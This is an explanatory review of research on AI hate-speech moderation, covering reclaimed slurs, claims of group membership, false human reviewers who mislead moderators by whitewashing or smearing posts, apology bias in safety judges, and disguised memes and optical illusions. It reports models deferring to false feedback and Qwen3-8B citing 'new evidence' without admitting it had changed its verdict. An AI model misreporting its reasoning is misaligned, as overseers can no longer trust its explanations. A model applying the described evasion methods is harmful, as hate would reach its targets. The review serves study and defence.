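Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed within Black communities. The middle column gives reason to doubt this, because it shows that the people who labelled the n-word posts agreed no better than chance. Their majority vote is therefore a very unreliable standard, and even a moderator with an excellent understanding of the word could score close to zero against it.

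Better evidence of over-flagging comes from a different question. The same people said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post, supposing first that a member of the targeted group had written it and then that an outsider had. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score. For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to the answers about outsiders (an average distance of 0.14) than to those about members (0.42), and no post containing the word scored below 0.40. For the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to the answers about members (0.18 against 0.22), and for the f-word there was almost no difference.

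The other systems also made most of their clearest errors on reclaimed posts. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers built it mainly to judge requests to chatbots, so social media posts are outside its intended use. Llama Guard 3 often flagged the f-word and the n-word even when they were reclaimed.

OpenAI's service wrongly gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but it also gave hate scores near zero to many openly derogatory posts containing the b-word. The b-word is now common in everyday speech and brand names, so it is probably a weaker statistical sign of hostility than the other two slurs.

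### What definitions in the prompt changed

Chance and Chang then gave the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. For ShieldGemma, they stated in its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard returned the same kind of output whatever the prompt, so the researchers couldn't steer them. The F1 scores below are for recognising reclaimed posts, not hateful posts as before.

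| System | F1 without definitions | Effect of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Slightly above OpenAI's service | Rose |
| Gemma 2 | Among the lowest | Rose |
| Llama 3 | About the same as Llama Guard 3 | Fell |
| WildChat | Above WildGuard | Fell |
| OpenAI's service | Slightly below GPT-4o | Rose |
| ShieldGemma | 0.45 | Rose to 0.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | About the same as Llama 3 | Not applicable |
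| WildGuard | 0.00 | Not applicable |

These gains are less impressive than they look. Because most of the posts are reclaimed, a system that labelled every post as reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's improved score. A rise in F1 can therefore mean that a system became more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart.

The added sentence lowered ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A derogatory post that had scored 0.54 might now score 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5, and be missed. Chance and Chang are right that the exemption increases the risk of such misses. They also describe the change as a uniform shift that didn't help the model tell the two kinds of post apart, which is slightly too harsh, since the scores of reclaimed posts fell twice as far.

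The definitions changed the models' reasons more consistently than their verdicts. Explanations written without the definitions mentioned features of the posts such as emojis, hashtags and colloquial usage, but when the prompt included them, the models repeated its vocabulary whichever verdict they gave. For example, "reclamatory" became the most distinctive term in explanations of why the n-word was derogatory. The explanations for the three slurs also became much more alike, although the communities use the slurs differently. For each slur, most of Gemma 2's changed verdicts were correct, while Llama 3 and WildChat generally introduced more errors than they fixed.

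The comparison tests more than definitions, because the longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. The people who labelled the posts had made the same assumption, but the shorter prompt didn't mention it, so some of the improvement may come from that instruction. OpenAI's results need particular caution because the audit describes its service as returning scores but also attributes written verdicts and reasons to it.

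### Telling a model who wrote the post

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, directly tested how the speaker's identity affects whether a post is judged harmful. They made 109 templates from tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns and inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Gender-queer annotators then judged each post twice, once as if written by a member of the group the slur refers to and once as if written by an outsider. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when the supposed writer was a member and 82.4% when the supposed writer was an outsider.

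The definition they used partly explains that gap. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, applied only to outsiders.

Five models judged the posts, and three of those models could also take information about the author. The table gives these three models' results for posts by group members, both without any added information and when told that the author was a member and given four worked examples. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

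| Model | Flags that were correct | Harmful posts caught | Change in number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 18%, then 31% | 97%, then 90% | −46% |
| LLaMA 2 | 19%, then 40% | 90%, then 78% | −59% |
| Mistral | 24%, then 32% | 65%, then 28% | −68% |

Stating that the author belonged to the targeted group, without giving examples, led LLaMA 2 to flag slightly more posts than before. With the examples, it flagged less than half as many. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 missed relatively few of the harmful posts, while Mistral missed most of them. Worked examples thus reduced flagging, which definitions alone did not reliably do in Chance and Chang's audit, although that audit covered different models and slurs.

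This is the closest any of the research comes to testing an impostor. The researchers stated the writer's group membership in the instructions to LLaMA 2. The text of each post is the same whoever wrote it, so an outsider's false claim would have produced the same 59% reduction if it had appeared in those instructions. The annotators considered most of these posts harmful when they came from outsiders. But a platform would be unlikely to repeat a stranger's unverified claim in its instructions.

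Wording that implies the author belongs to the group seems to help much less. Annotators agreed that 464 of the posts implied this, for instance because the author said "us". Only about 15 of these were harmful, so a low share of correct flags was unavoidable, but the published figures imply that GPT-3.5 still wrongly flagged around 60% of the harmless ones. Without information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with 5% or less of the variation in the annotators' scores.

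### Stated and implied ethnicity

In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) also put the speaker's identity in the text, but they did not choose sentences for containing reclaimed slurs. They took 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and gave each one a British, Indian, Singaporean, Jamaican or African-American speaker. One version presented the sentence as a quotation, introduced by a phrase naming the speaker's ethnicity. In the other, Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence in a matching dialect. The table shows how many verdicts changed, as a range across the five ethnicities.

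| Model | Ethnicity stated | Ethnicity implied by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12–24% | 12–15% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3–4% | 9–13% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10–13% | 20–23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 8–11% |

Malik and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which verdicts changed more often. In their introduction, they report more changes among sentences that the models had first judged harmless. In their detailed results, they report that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B tended to keep those verdicts, and that most models mainly changed verdicts from hateful to harmless. If the second account is right, people could hide hate by writing it in another group's dialect.

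The rewriting may have produced some of those changes by making the sentences milder. In one published example, a threat to shoot children became a threat to beat them. Llama-3-8B also refused 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, returning apologies instead. If those apologies stayed in the test, they could account for up to a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's changed verdicts on dialect. The stated version avoids the rewriting, but it turns every sentence into reported speech, and the study had no version with an unidentified speaker for comparison.

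Harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" when the speaker was identified as African-American or Jamaican than when the speaker was given one of the other identities. The identity cue therefore increased over-flagging for those two groups, but it would have to reduce over-flagging to be useful as a disguise.

### Looking at the author's profile

A 2026 competition tested whether looking beyond the post helps to identify reclaimed slurs. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, gave 19 teams 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ+ terms in Italian, Spanish and English, and asked them to identify the reclaimed uses. For Italian and Spanish, the teams could also use the author's profile biography. In the 24 cases where the same system ran with and without the biography, including it lowered the score 15 times and raised it nine times. The largest gain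 was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest loss was 0.15. Many biographies gave only a home town or a taste in music.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to guess from each post and biography in the same material whether the author showed signs of belonging to or supporting the LGBTQ+ community. They then used these guesses to train part of their system. The system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system, and chance could explain both differences. The researchers treat the guesses as cues in the text, not as verified identity. They also warn about privacy and stereotyping, since a moderator that worked this way would be guessing people's sexual orientation or gender identity.

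The best systems for Italian scored about 0.90, but three forms of one slur made the task easier. They appeared 61 times in the test posts, always in reclaimed uses. A model could learn to accept those spellings without taking the speaker into account, and would then accept them from outsiders too. The winning system for English, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, scored only 0.64, though the human labels on the English posts were also much less consistent.

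### How good a disguise the exemption is

No published study appears to have tested outsiders who pose as members of a group. This excludes false claims made by a reviewer instead of the poster. Such a test would need hostile posts by known outsiders, with and without a false claim of membership. Dorn and colleagues varied the supposed author of posts that real members had written, mostly in a friendly spirit. Their study therefore addresses a different problem from recognising an attack presented as pride.

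The available evidence suggests that the exemption is a weaker disguise than the theory predicts. Claiming to belong to the group does little to get a slur past a moderator that flags most genuine members, and nothing against WildGuard. A blind spot caused by the moderator's values should favour language about pride and community, but in these tests such language often failed to outweigh the slur. The commercial services also over-flag minority names, which is consistent with these results. Word statistics explain the main exception, the b-word on OpenAI's service, better than a written exemption or the moderator's values do.

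Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow the exemption more closely. That would be fairer to members but could make false claims of membership more effective. ShieldGemma's scores for derogatory posts fell when its policy exempted reclaimed language, and the examples that made LLaMA 2 fairer to members also made it more dependent on accurate information about the author.

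A stricter rule would do little to solve this unless the moderator could also tell members of the targeted group from impostors. Suppose 1,000 posts use a slur in apparent self-reference, 950 by members and 50 by impostors, and a moderator flags and removes 60% of each. Raising the rate to 80% would remove 10 more posts by impostors and 190 more by members.

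## False reviewers who call hate a joke

A reviewer can also claim that a slur is only friendly in-group talk. In some workflows, an AI moderator judges a post, a human reviewer comments on the verdict, and the model then judges the post again. Honest comments correct the model's mistakes, but a dishonest or careless reviewer can lead it to reverse a correct verdict without any change to the post.

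*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a model can be misled in two ways. Whitewashing excuses hate as humour, quotation or in-group talk so that the model misses it. Smearing accuses harmless text of hidden prejudice so that the model wrongly flags it.

### Judging the same post twice

Each model first labelled a post as hateful or normal, using a definition of hate speech that covers implied as well as explicit hostility. It then received the post again, together with its own verdict and invented feedback from a supposedly trained human reviewer, and gave a second verdict. The reviewer always argued for the wrong label, in one of four ways:

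- a bare verdict with no explanation
- a verdict with a reason specific to the post
- a verdict with a general rule, which narrowed the definition of hate for whitewashing and widened it for smearing
- a verdict with both the rule and the reason.

Linguists wrote the rules, and GPT-5.1 generated the reasons. People then checked the reasons for relevance and plausibility, and revised or discarded the few that failed. Every model received the same reasons.

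The posts came from two collections. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains 44,671 social media posts involving stereotypes and social biases. The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) contains 19,133 posts, and much of the hate in them depends on context. The table gives accuracy on SBIC. Hateful and harmless posts count equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No feedback | Bare verdict | Reason | Rule | Rule and reason |
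|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 71% | 72% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 65% | 61% | 44% | 52% |
| Claude 4.5 | 86% | 42% | 49% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 47% | 67% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 24% | 6% | 12% | 4% |

Under the feedback that damaged each model most, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 63.4% and Gemini 2.5's from 84.8% to 43.7%. A platform that compared only their accuracy without this feedback would not have seen the difference. These are worst-case figures, because they assume a reviewer who is wrong about every post.

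Larger models were not safer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model was 65% accurate on SBIC without feedback, and the 9-billion-parameter model was 79% accurate. With the rule and reason, accuracy was 43% for the smaller model and 20% for the larger. The smaller model did better mainly because it called almost everything hateful, so it kept most of its correct verdicts on hateful posts but lost nearly all of those on other posts.

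### Which way the models gave in

The next table shows how far accuracy fell, as a share of its starting level, when the reviewer gave both a rule and a reason. The false reviewer agreed with models that had started out wrong, so each figure is roughly the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer overturned.

| Model | SBIC: hateful posts | SBIC: harmless posts | IHC: hateful posts | IHC: harmless posts |
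|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 28% | 22% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28% | 51% | 29% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 | 59% | 54% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 90% | 39% | 94% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 8% | 67% | 4% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 89% | 99% | 94% |

Lu and colleagues leave Claude and Llama out of their main comparison. Across the other four models, accuracy on IHC fell by an average of 69.7% (41 percentage points) for harmless posts and 23.1% (20 points) for hateful ones. Most models were therefore more easily misled into flagging harmless posts than into clearing hateful ones.

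Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, was more easily swayed to call hateful posts harmless than the reverse. The difference is clearest when the false reviewer gave a verdict without reasons, because stronger arguments overturned nearly all of the model's judgments. On SBIC, a verdict without reasons cut its accuracy by 83% on hateful posts and 50% on harmless ones.

Lu and colleagues describe these leanings as stable features of each model, which fits Gemma and Llama better than GPT-5.1. On SBIC, GPT-5.1 was easier to sway towards excusing content when the feedback included a rule, but on IHC it was easier to sway towards flagging it. For Claude, the easier direction depended on the form of the feedback.

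In whitewashing, a reviewer excuses a post by saying that the writer was joking or was talking to friends from the same group. The four main models usually resisted this better than they resisted an accusation. If AI moderators were generally lenient towards sympathetic framing, whitewashing should have been the easier attack, so the result is evidence against a general leniency. It is only indirect evidence, because the excuse came from a reviewer and the posts themselves carried no added disguise. A readiness to flag could also itself be a value leaning, if safety tuning taught the models that a wrongful removal is better than a missed attack.

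The wording of the task may explain some of the imbalance. The models' definition of hate speech covered implied hostility, which supported a reviewer who claimed to find hidden prejudice and contradicted one who wanted only direct attacks to count, so models that followed their original instructions would resist whitewashing more. But the imbalance also appeared when the reviewer gave a verdict without a rule or reason. On SBIC, such a verdict cut Gemini's accuracy by 41% on harmless posts and 8% on hateful ones.

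Some of the reversals may be defensible. Before any feedback, the four main models disagreed with 24% to 35% of IHC's labels. One published example of a "normal" post mentions white supremacy without making the writer's view of it clear.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* suggests another reason why harmless posts are easy to smear. The researchers asked three models to imagine who might have written short, harmless comments, and in what situation. The imagined situations leaned more towards politics, debates and conspiracy theories for comments the models had wrongly flagged than for those they had correctly passed. A reviewer who smears a post may therefore supply the kind of hostile context that a model already tends to imagine. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B showed the same tendency and was still easier to talk into excusing hateful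 posts than into smearing harmless ones.

### Deference to the reviewer

The models may simply have believed the person correcting them, in which case their attitude to jokes or minority groups had little to do with their changed verdicts. The bare verdict tests this best because it contains no excuse or accusation that could sway a model. It cut Claude 4.5's accuracy on SBIC from 86% to 42%. Adding a reason raised Claude's accuracy slightly, perhaps because a bad argument gave it something to reject. GPT-5.1 and Gemma lost only three or four points to a bare verdict but much more when the reviewer argued the case, so deference alone doesn't explain their results.

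Lu and colleagues also tested an honest reviewer, who argued for the correct label in the same format. With a rule and a reason, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC from 76% to 97%, while the false reviewer lowered it to 22%. If q is the share of feedback that is false, the expected result is:

accuracy = 97% × (1 − q) + 22% × q

This drops below the original 76% once q exceeds about 0.29, assuming false feedback falls on posts at random. Feedback therefore helps this model as long as reviewers are right more than about 71% of the time. But a model that follows its reviewer so closely is a poor second opinion, and would not be a good check on a reviewer acting in bad faith.

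The same deference appears where no group or cause is involved. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as logic and medicine, then challenged their answers with conflicting ones from other models. On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56% of the time when it came with full reasoning in a user's follow-up, but chose it 44% of the time when they judged the two answers side by side. Seven of the eight models adopted it more often when it came from the user. Asserting the other answer without any reasoning succeeded 85% of the time.

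Deference is probably worse in hate speech moderation. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models and found that they deferred more often on questions without a single correct answer than on factual ones, and more to an expert's suggestion than to a user's. Lu and colleagues combined both conditions by asking for a judgement about offence and describing the reviewer as trained.

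Deference could still be a product of training in values. Researchers often blame preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy (the tendency to adopt and flatter a user's views) at each training stage of three open models. The models already had at least 92% of their final sycophancy before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of it came from the initial training on large amounts of text and the example questions and answers that followed. A model can therefore learn to defer without being rewarded for pleasing people, although the developers' choice of examples still matters.

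Lu and colleagues always used a trained reviewer as the source of the excuse. To separate deference from values, researchers could keep the excuse the same and change its source. If a model accepts the excuse from a trained reviewer but rejects it from an anonymous user, the model is mostly responding to the source. If it accepts the excuse from anyone, and more readily for some groups or causes, a value leaning becomes more likely.

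### Second rounds and attempted defences

The effect of false feedback lasted beyond one exchange. When a second message added a different kind of argument, accuracy fell by a further average of 18.3% for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. (Lu and colleagues don't make clear whether these are percentage points.) A neutral request to reconsider also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by another 9% to 14%, possibly because such a request suggests that the current answer is wrong.

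Lu and colleagues tried three remedies that require no retraining. One added a second reviewer, who argued for the correct label before the false reviewer spoke. The other two were instructions given after the model had changed its verdict, one to recheck the label while disregarding any commands hidden in the feedback, and the other to ignore the reviewer's opinion and judge the text from scratch. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on SBIC against the rule and reason.

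| Condition | Hateful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 15% | 33% | 76% |
| False feedback | 62% | 94% | 22% |
| With an opposing reviewer | Under 1% | 92% | 54% |
| With an instruction to recheck | 65% | 79% | 28% |
| With an instruction to judge afresh | 58% | 53% | 44% |

The opposing reviewer produced the largest gain in accuracy, but the gain is misleading. Flagging every post would score 50%, and Qwen3-8B flagged almost every post when the two reviewers disagreed. Its sensitivity (d′) returned to about 1.5, the level it had without feedback, but its threshold for flagging had dropped very low. Even the recovery in d′ may be partly artificial, since the correct reviewer always spoke first and the model could have used the order to work out the answer.

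With this remedy, both models leaned towards flagging when the feedback conflicted. One model still flagged hateful posts after the last reviewer called them acceptable, and it usually flagged harmless posts after the last reviewer called them hateful. If it had simply deferred to the last reviewer, it would not have flagged the hateful posts. Gemma followed the same pattern, flagging 99% of the hateful SBIC posts and 76% of the harmless ones.

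Telling Qwen to judge afresh worked better than telling it to recheck, but this mostly corrected harmless posts that had been wrongly flagged and barely reduced the number of hateful posts it missed. Gemma gained less than three points on SBIC from either instruction. Neither instruction would do much to help a platform worried about whitewashing.

Lu and colleagues also credit prompts that ask for explicit reasoning, but give no figures for them. Feng and colleagues give figures for factual questions. On questions it had originally answered correctly, Llama-3.1-8B adopted an expert's wrong suggestion 51% of the time when it answered directly and 18% of the time when it reasoned first. Reasoning first lowered this rate for five of the six models, but raised it from 16% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

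Reasoning can also hide the deference that remains. Feng and colleagues found models inventing facts or making calculation errors that supported the suggested answer. Qwen3-8B did something similar when Lu and colleagues asked it to explain its final verdicts in the moderation test. After feedback containing only a rule, 8% of its explanations for IHC posts mentioned that the verdict had changed, while 34% cited newly found evidence for the reviewer's label without mentioning the change. Anyone reading the latter could easily think the model had reached its verdict independently.

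Retraining worked far better. The team trained three small models on examples of this kind of feedback and tested them against the rule and reason. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SBIC under false feedback rose from 4% to 86%, almost the same as the retrained model's accuracy without feedback. The remaining problem was mostly smearing. But Lu and colleagues don't report how the retrained models responded to honest feedback, and a model that had learned to ignore all reviewers would also do well on this test.

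A dishonest human reviewer who makes the final decision can leave hate online without persuading a model. Misleading the model is more dangerous where the model decides, or where its verdict is supposed to catch bad reviewers.

X runs a live system in which the model Grok drafts fact-checking notes and revises them after human feedback, though the system doesn't judge hate speech. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 211,850 ratings and suggestions on these notes. Grok often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. A reviewer's assurance that a post is only a joke resembles those judgements. The system needs at least five ratings before it scores a note, so one false reviewer has limited influence.

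### Apologies that sway safety judges

A reviewer's comment reaches the model from outside the post, but a hostile user has to put the cue in the post itself. Research on AI safety judges, which are language models that rate how safe a chatbot's answers are, gives some idea of how well that works. Their task is related to moderation but easier to control in an experiment.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about toxicity, self-harm, misinformation and other dangers. In one test, they paired each answer with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology, of the kind chatbots use when they refuse a request, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copies by a net 97%. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apology by at least 39%, while Command R disfavoured it by 49%.

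Comparing near-identical answers exaggerates the effect, because even a tiny preference can decide every pair. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's answers raised its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the answers changed the win rate by as much as 29 points.

The most likely cause is word statistics. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an apology usually signals a safe answer, and the judges relied on it even when dangerous content followed. A general preference for polite or respectable language fits the results less well, because invented citations of respectable sources did not help an answer with any judge in the realistic test, and several judges marked it down. Claims of authority inside the judged text did not sway the models here, although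 a reviewer's authority did in Lu and colleagues' study.

Panels of judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. The best one combined three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts. Clearer instructions may help some models more. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that added framing barely affected most of eight automatic judges but reversed 20% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts. A prompt to grade only the content cut that share to 2%.

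## Memes, overlaid text and hidden images

A meme is usually a picture with words written over it. Its hostility may come from the combination of the two, and the symbol or phrase that disguises it could be in either. An AI moderator therefore has to recognise what the picture shows, read the words and work out how each affects the meaning of the other. Research on memes mostly documents failures at these steps. Little of it tests whether moderators are more lenient towards an image that contains something they favour.

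### How a model combines a picture with words

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It encodes an image as visual tokens and processes them together with the text tokens (*Beyond Hate*, 2026). *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) gives typical sizes. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, divided into squares of 14 by 14, becomes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens, and the instructions and question add about 180. Because the model processes all these tokens together, how it interprets a word can depend on the picture.

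Simpler systems score the picture and the words separately, then add or average the scores. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, give two examples that show why this fails, both of them mean but not hateful. One puts "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk, and the other puts "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed. Each sentence and each picture is harmless by itself. If the pictures trade places, the insults more or less disappear, but the four parts are the same as before, so their scores have the same total:

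(skunk + smell) + (tumbleweed + love) = (skunk + love) + (tumbleweed + smell)

If both insulting memes score above the threshold, at least one of the harmless ones must too. This is true whatever scores the text and images are given separately, so the moderator has to judge the text and image together.

### How the harmless variants were built

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that weren't in English, broke other rules or contained slurs, because slurs are hateful whatever the picture. They rebuilt many of the rest on stock photographs that conveyed the same meaning, and other annotators rated the results.

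For each hateful meme, the annotators looked for the smallest change to the picture or the words that would make it harmless. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses, or the sentence with a plain remark about how skunks smell. A model that has only learned to flag certain words or pictures will get these variants wrong.

The finished dataset contains 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40% are hateful only when the picture and words are combined, and 10% are hateful because of one part alone, almost always the words. Another 20% were made harmless by changing the picture and 20% by changing the words. The remaining 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

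Even with the variants, a model could in theory reach 80% accuracy without looking at the picture. If it flagged every sentence that would be hateful with some picture, it would be wrong only about the 20% of memes in which the picture had changed. The text-only model that Kiela and colleagues tested scored far below that.

### Scores in 2020 and 2026

The best published result among recent systems comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and compared it with other open systems. They left out closed models such as OpenAI's because their safety filters might block answers about very harmful memes. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a closed model, GPT-5-mini, without special training for the task.

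| System | Accuracy on Hateful Memes |
|---|---|
| Picture only (2020) | 53% |
| Words only (2020) | 63% |
| Separate scores, averaged (2020) | 63% |
| Best joint model (2020) | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no special training (2026) | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini, no special training (2026) | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained by Xu and colleagues (2026) | 83.5% |
| Trained human annotators (2020) | 84.7% |

Averaging separate scores for the words and the picture barely improved accuracy, as the skunk example would lead us to expect. The best trained system is now nearly as accurate as the human annotators, who were not experts. It also scores above the 80% that words alone could achieve, so it must be using the pictures at least some of the time.

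Xu and colleagues' training results suggest that missing knowledge caused many of the earlier errors. Before training the model to classify memes, they taught it background about each training meme, such as the historical event it alluded to, drawing on Wikipedia. This raised accuracy from 75.6% to 81.9%, and extra training on borderline cases raised it further. But the language model that wrote the background was given each meme's label, hateful or not, so some of the gain may come from learning how to justify a label.

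General models still lag behind specialised ones. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was the best general model on HarMeme, a collection of memes about COVID-19 and American politics, and labelled 79% of 354 test memes correctly. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) had already reported 87% for a much smaller system trained for the task.

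### The same memes aimed at ten groups

A high score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Bhaskar and colleagues made 500 memes in ten versions each, changing only the target group, for 5,000 in total. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 74% on Hateful Memes to 58% on the new set. Two-thirds of the new memes are hateful, so flagging every meme as hateful would have scored 67%.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models rely on shortcuts specific to each dataset. The difficulty of the memes must also explain part of the drop, because the researchers chose 25 types that current models were known to mishandle.

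The models missed some memes that use compassionate wording to dehumanise their target, which resembles a value-induced blind spot. They also missed hate phrased as its opposite or as a scholarly denial. But they regularly flagged harmless counterspeech and ironic praise, so a kind or anti-hate message didn't guarantee leniency. The study didn't compare the compassionate memes with bluntly worded versions, so it doesn't show whether the compassionate wording caused the misses.

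The team's remedy gives some indication of the cause. Without changing the models' weights, they learned a small adjustment to the models' internal activity from 500 examples. This raised the average F1 score of a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL from 0.46 to 0.73. The models still missed some memes with compassionate wording, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to a lack of knowledge about the world. If they are right, the models missed these memes because they failed to understand what the kind words implied about the people shown, not because they excused the memes for sounding kind.

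### Why written words can outweigh the picture

Many image moderators rely on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it to match 400 million images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP's individual neurons and found that some respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man (OpenAI, *Multimodal neurons*).

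Writing can activate the same neuron as the object it names. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when researchers attached a handwritten note reading "iPod" to it. CLIP made this mistake because it had learned to associate the word with the object and gave the word more weight than the apple, not because it favoured iPods.

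Words in an image carry so much weight because of the captions that models are trained on. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) point out that web captions often repeat the words visible in an image instead of describing it, so a model learns to predict the caption by reading those words. In their tests of general image classification, not moderation, unrelated words and graphics also misled models. Having the models take account of the added graphics cut the rate of successful attacks by at most 15%.

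This reliance on text can make a meme detector look better at understanding pictures than it is. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that CLIP's image encoder classified memes much better than its text encoder, even though the 2020 results had shown pictures alone to be nearly useless. The image encoder was probably reading the words written on the picture.

### Altered memes

If moderators depend so heavily on overlaid words, adding a kind word to a meme might fool them as it did the early text filters. Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) tested this in *HateProof* by adding the word "love" to test memes. They also tried eight other alterations, including blurred text, speckles and scrambled pixels. They ran three detectors on memes from Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, a collection about hatred of women.

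The kind word had almost no effect. It lowered F1 by at most 0.5% and sometimes raised it, by as much as 2.9% on HarMeme. "Caress" gave the same results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the word was in tiny type and the text-extraction software may often have failed to read it. A legible word could have had a larger effect.

Distorting the image did far more damage. Heavy scrambling of the pixels lowered F1 on HarMeme by 25% to 28%, although the researchers mention losses of only up to 10% in their summary. On Hateful Memes, no alteration lowered F1 by more than 7%, perhaps because the detectors' scores started at only 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 on HarMeme. Aggarwal and colleagues altered the harmless memes as well as the hateful ones, so the losses could reflect harmless memes being flagged as well as hateful ones being missed.

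They then tried two kinds of retraining. The first trained the detector to treat altered copies of its training memes, such as blurred or misspelled ones, like the originals. The second added small disturbances to the detector's internal representation of each meme. A combined system averaged the two retrained detectors. The table shows the average loss in F1 across all nine alterations for one detector, UNITER.

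| Dataset | Loss before retraining | After training on altered copies | With the combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.8% | 0.9% | None |
| HarMeme | 9.9% | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| MAMI | 3.0% | 10.8% | 5.3% |

Training on altered copies alone didn't help on any of the three datasets. The combined system fully restored performance only on Hateful Memes, where very little had been lost. On HarMeme it recovered less than a tenth of the loss. On MAMI it reduced performance further, which Aggarwal and colleagues blame on the poor quality of the dataset's images.

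Retraining worked much better for one of Gröndahl and colleagues' text models, but Aggarwal and colleagues' test was harder and more realistic because their training was independent of the alterations they tested.

### Messages hidden in optical illusions

Image generators can also hide a word or symbol in the shapes of an ordinary scene, where people notice it when they step back or view the picture at a small size. Extremists have used such images to spread hate. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI moderators could detect them.

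They made 1,860 images from 62 hateful messages: 23 slurs or slang terms and 39 pictures of hate symbols. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of the images contained a complete and recognisable message. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 of these, and in the other 540 only after the picture was blurred or shrunk.

Qu and colleagues tested six image classifiers, four of them commercial, and nine vision-language models. They asked the vision-language models whether each image contained anything hateful, and two of their three prompts told the models to look for hidden patterns. The table shows how many hateful images four of the systems caught when the message was in plain view and when it was hidden.

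| System | Plain words | Plain symbols | Hidden words | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (best classifier) | 70% | 85% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 22% | 44% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87% | 90% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

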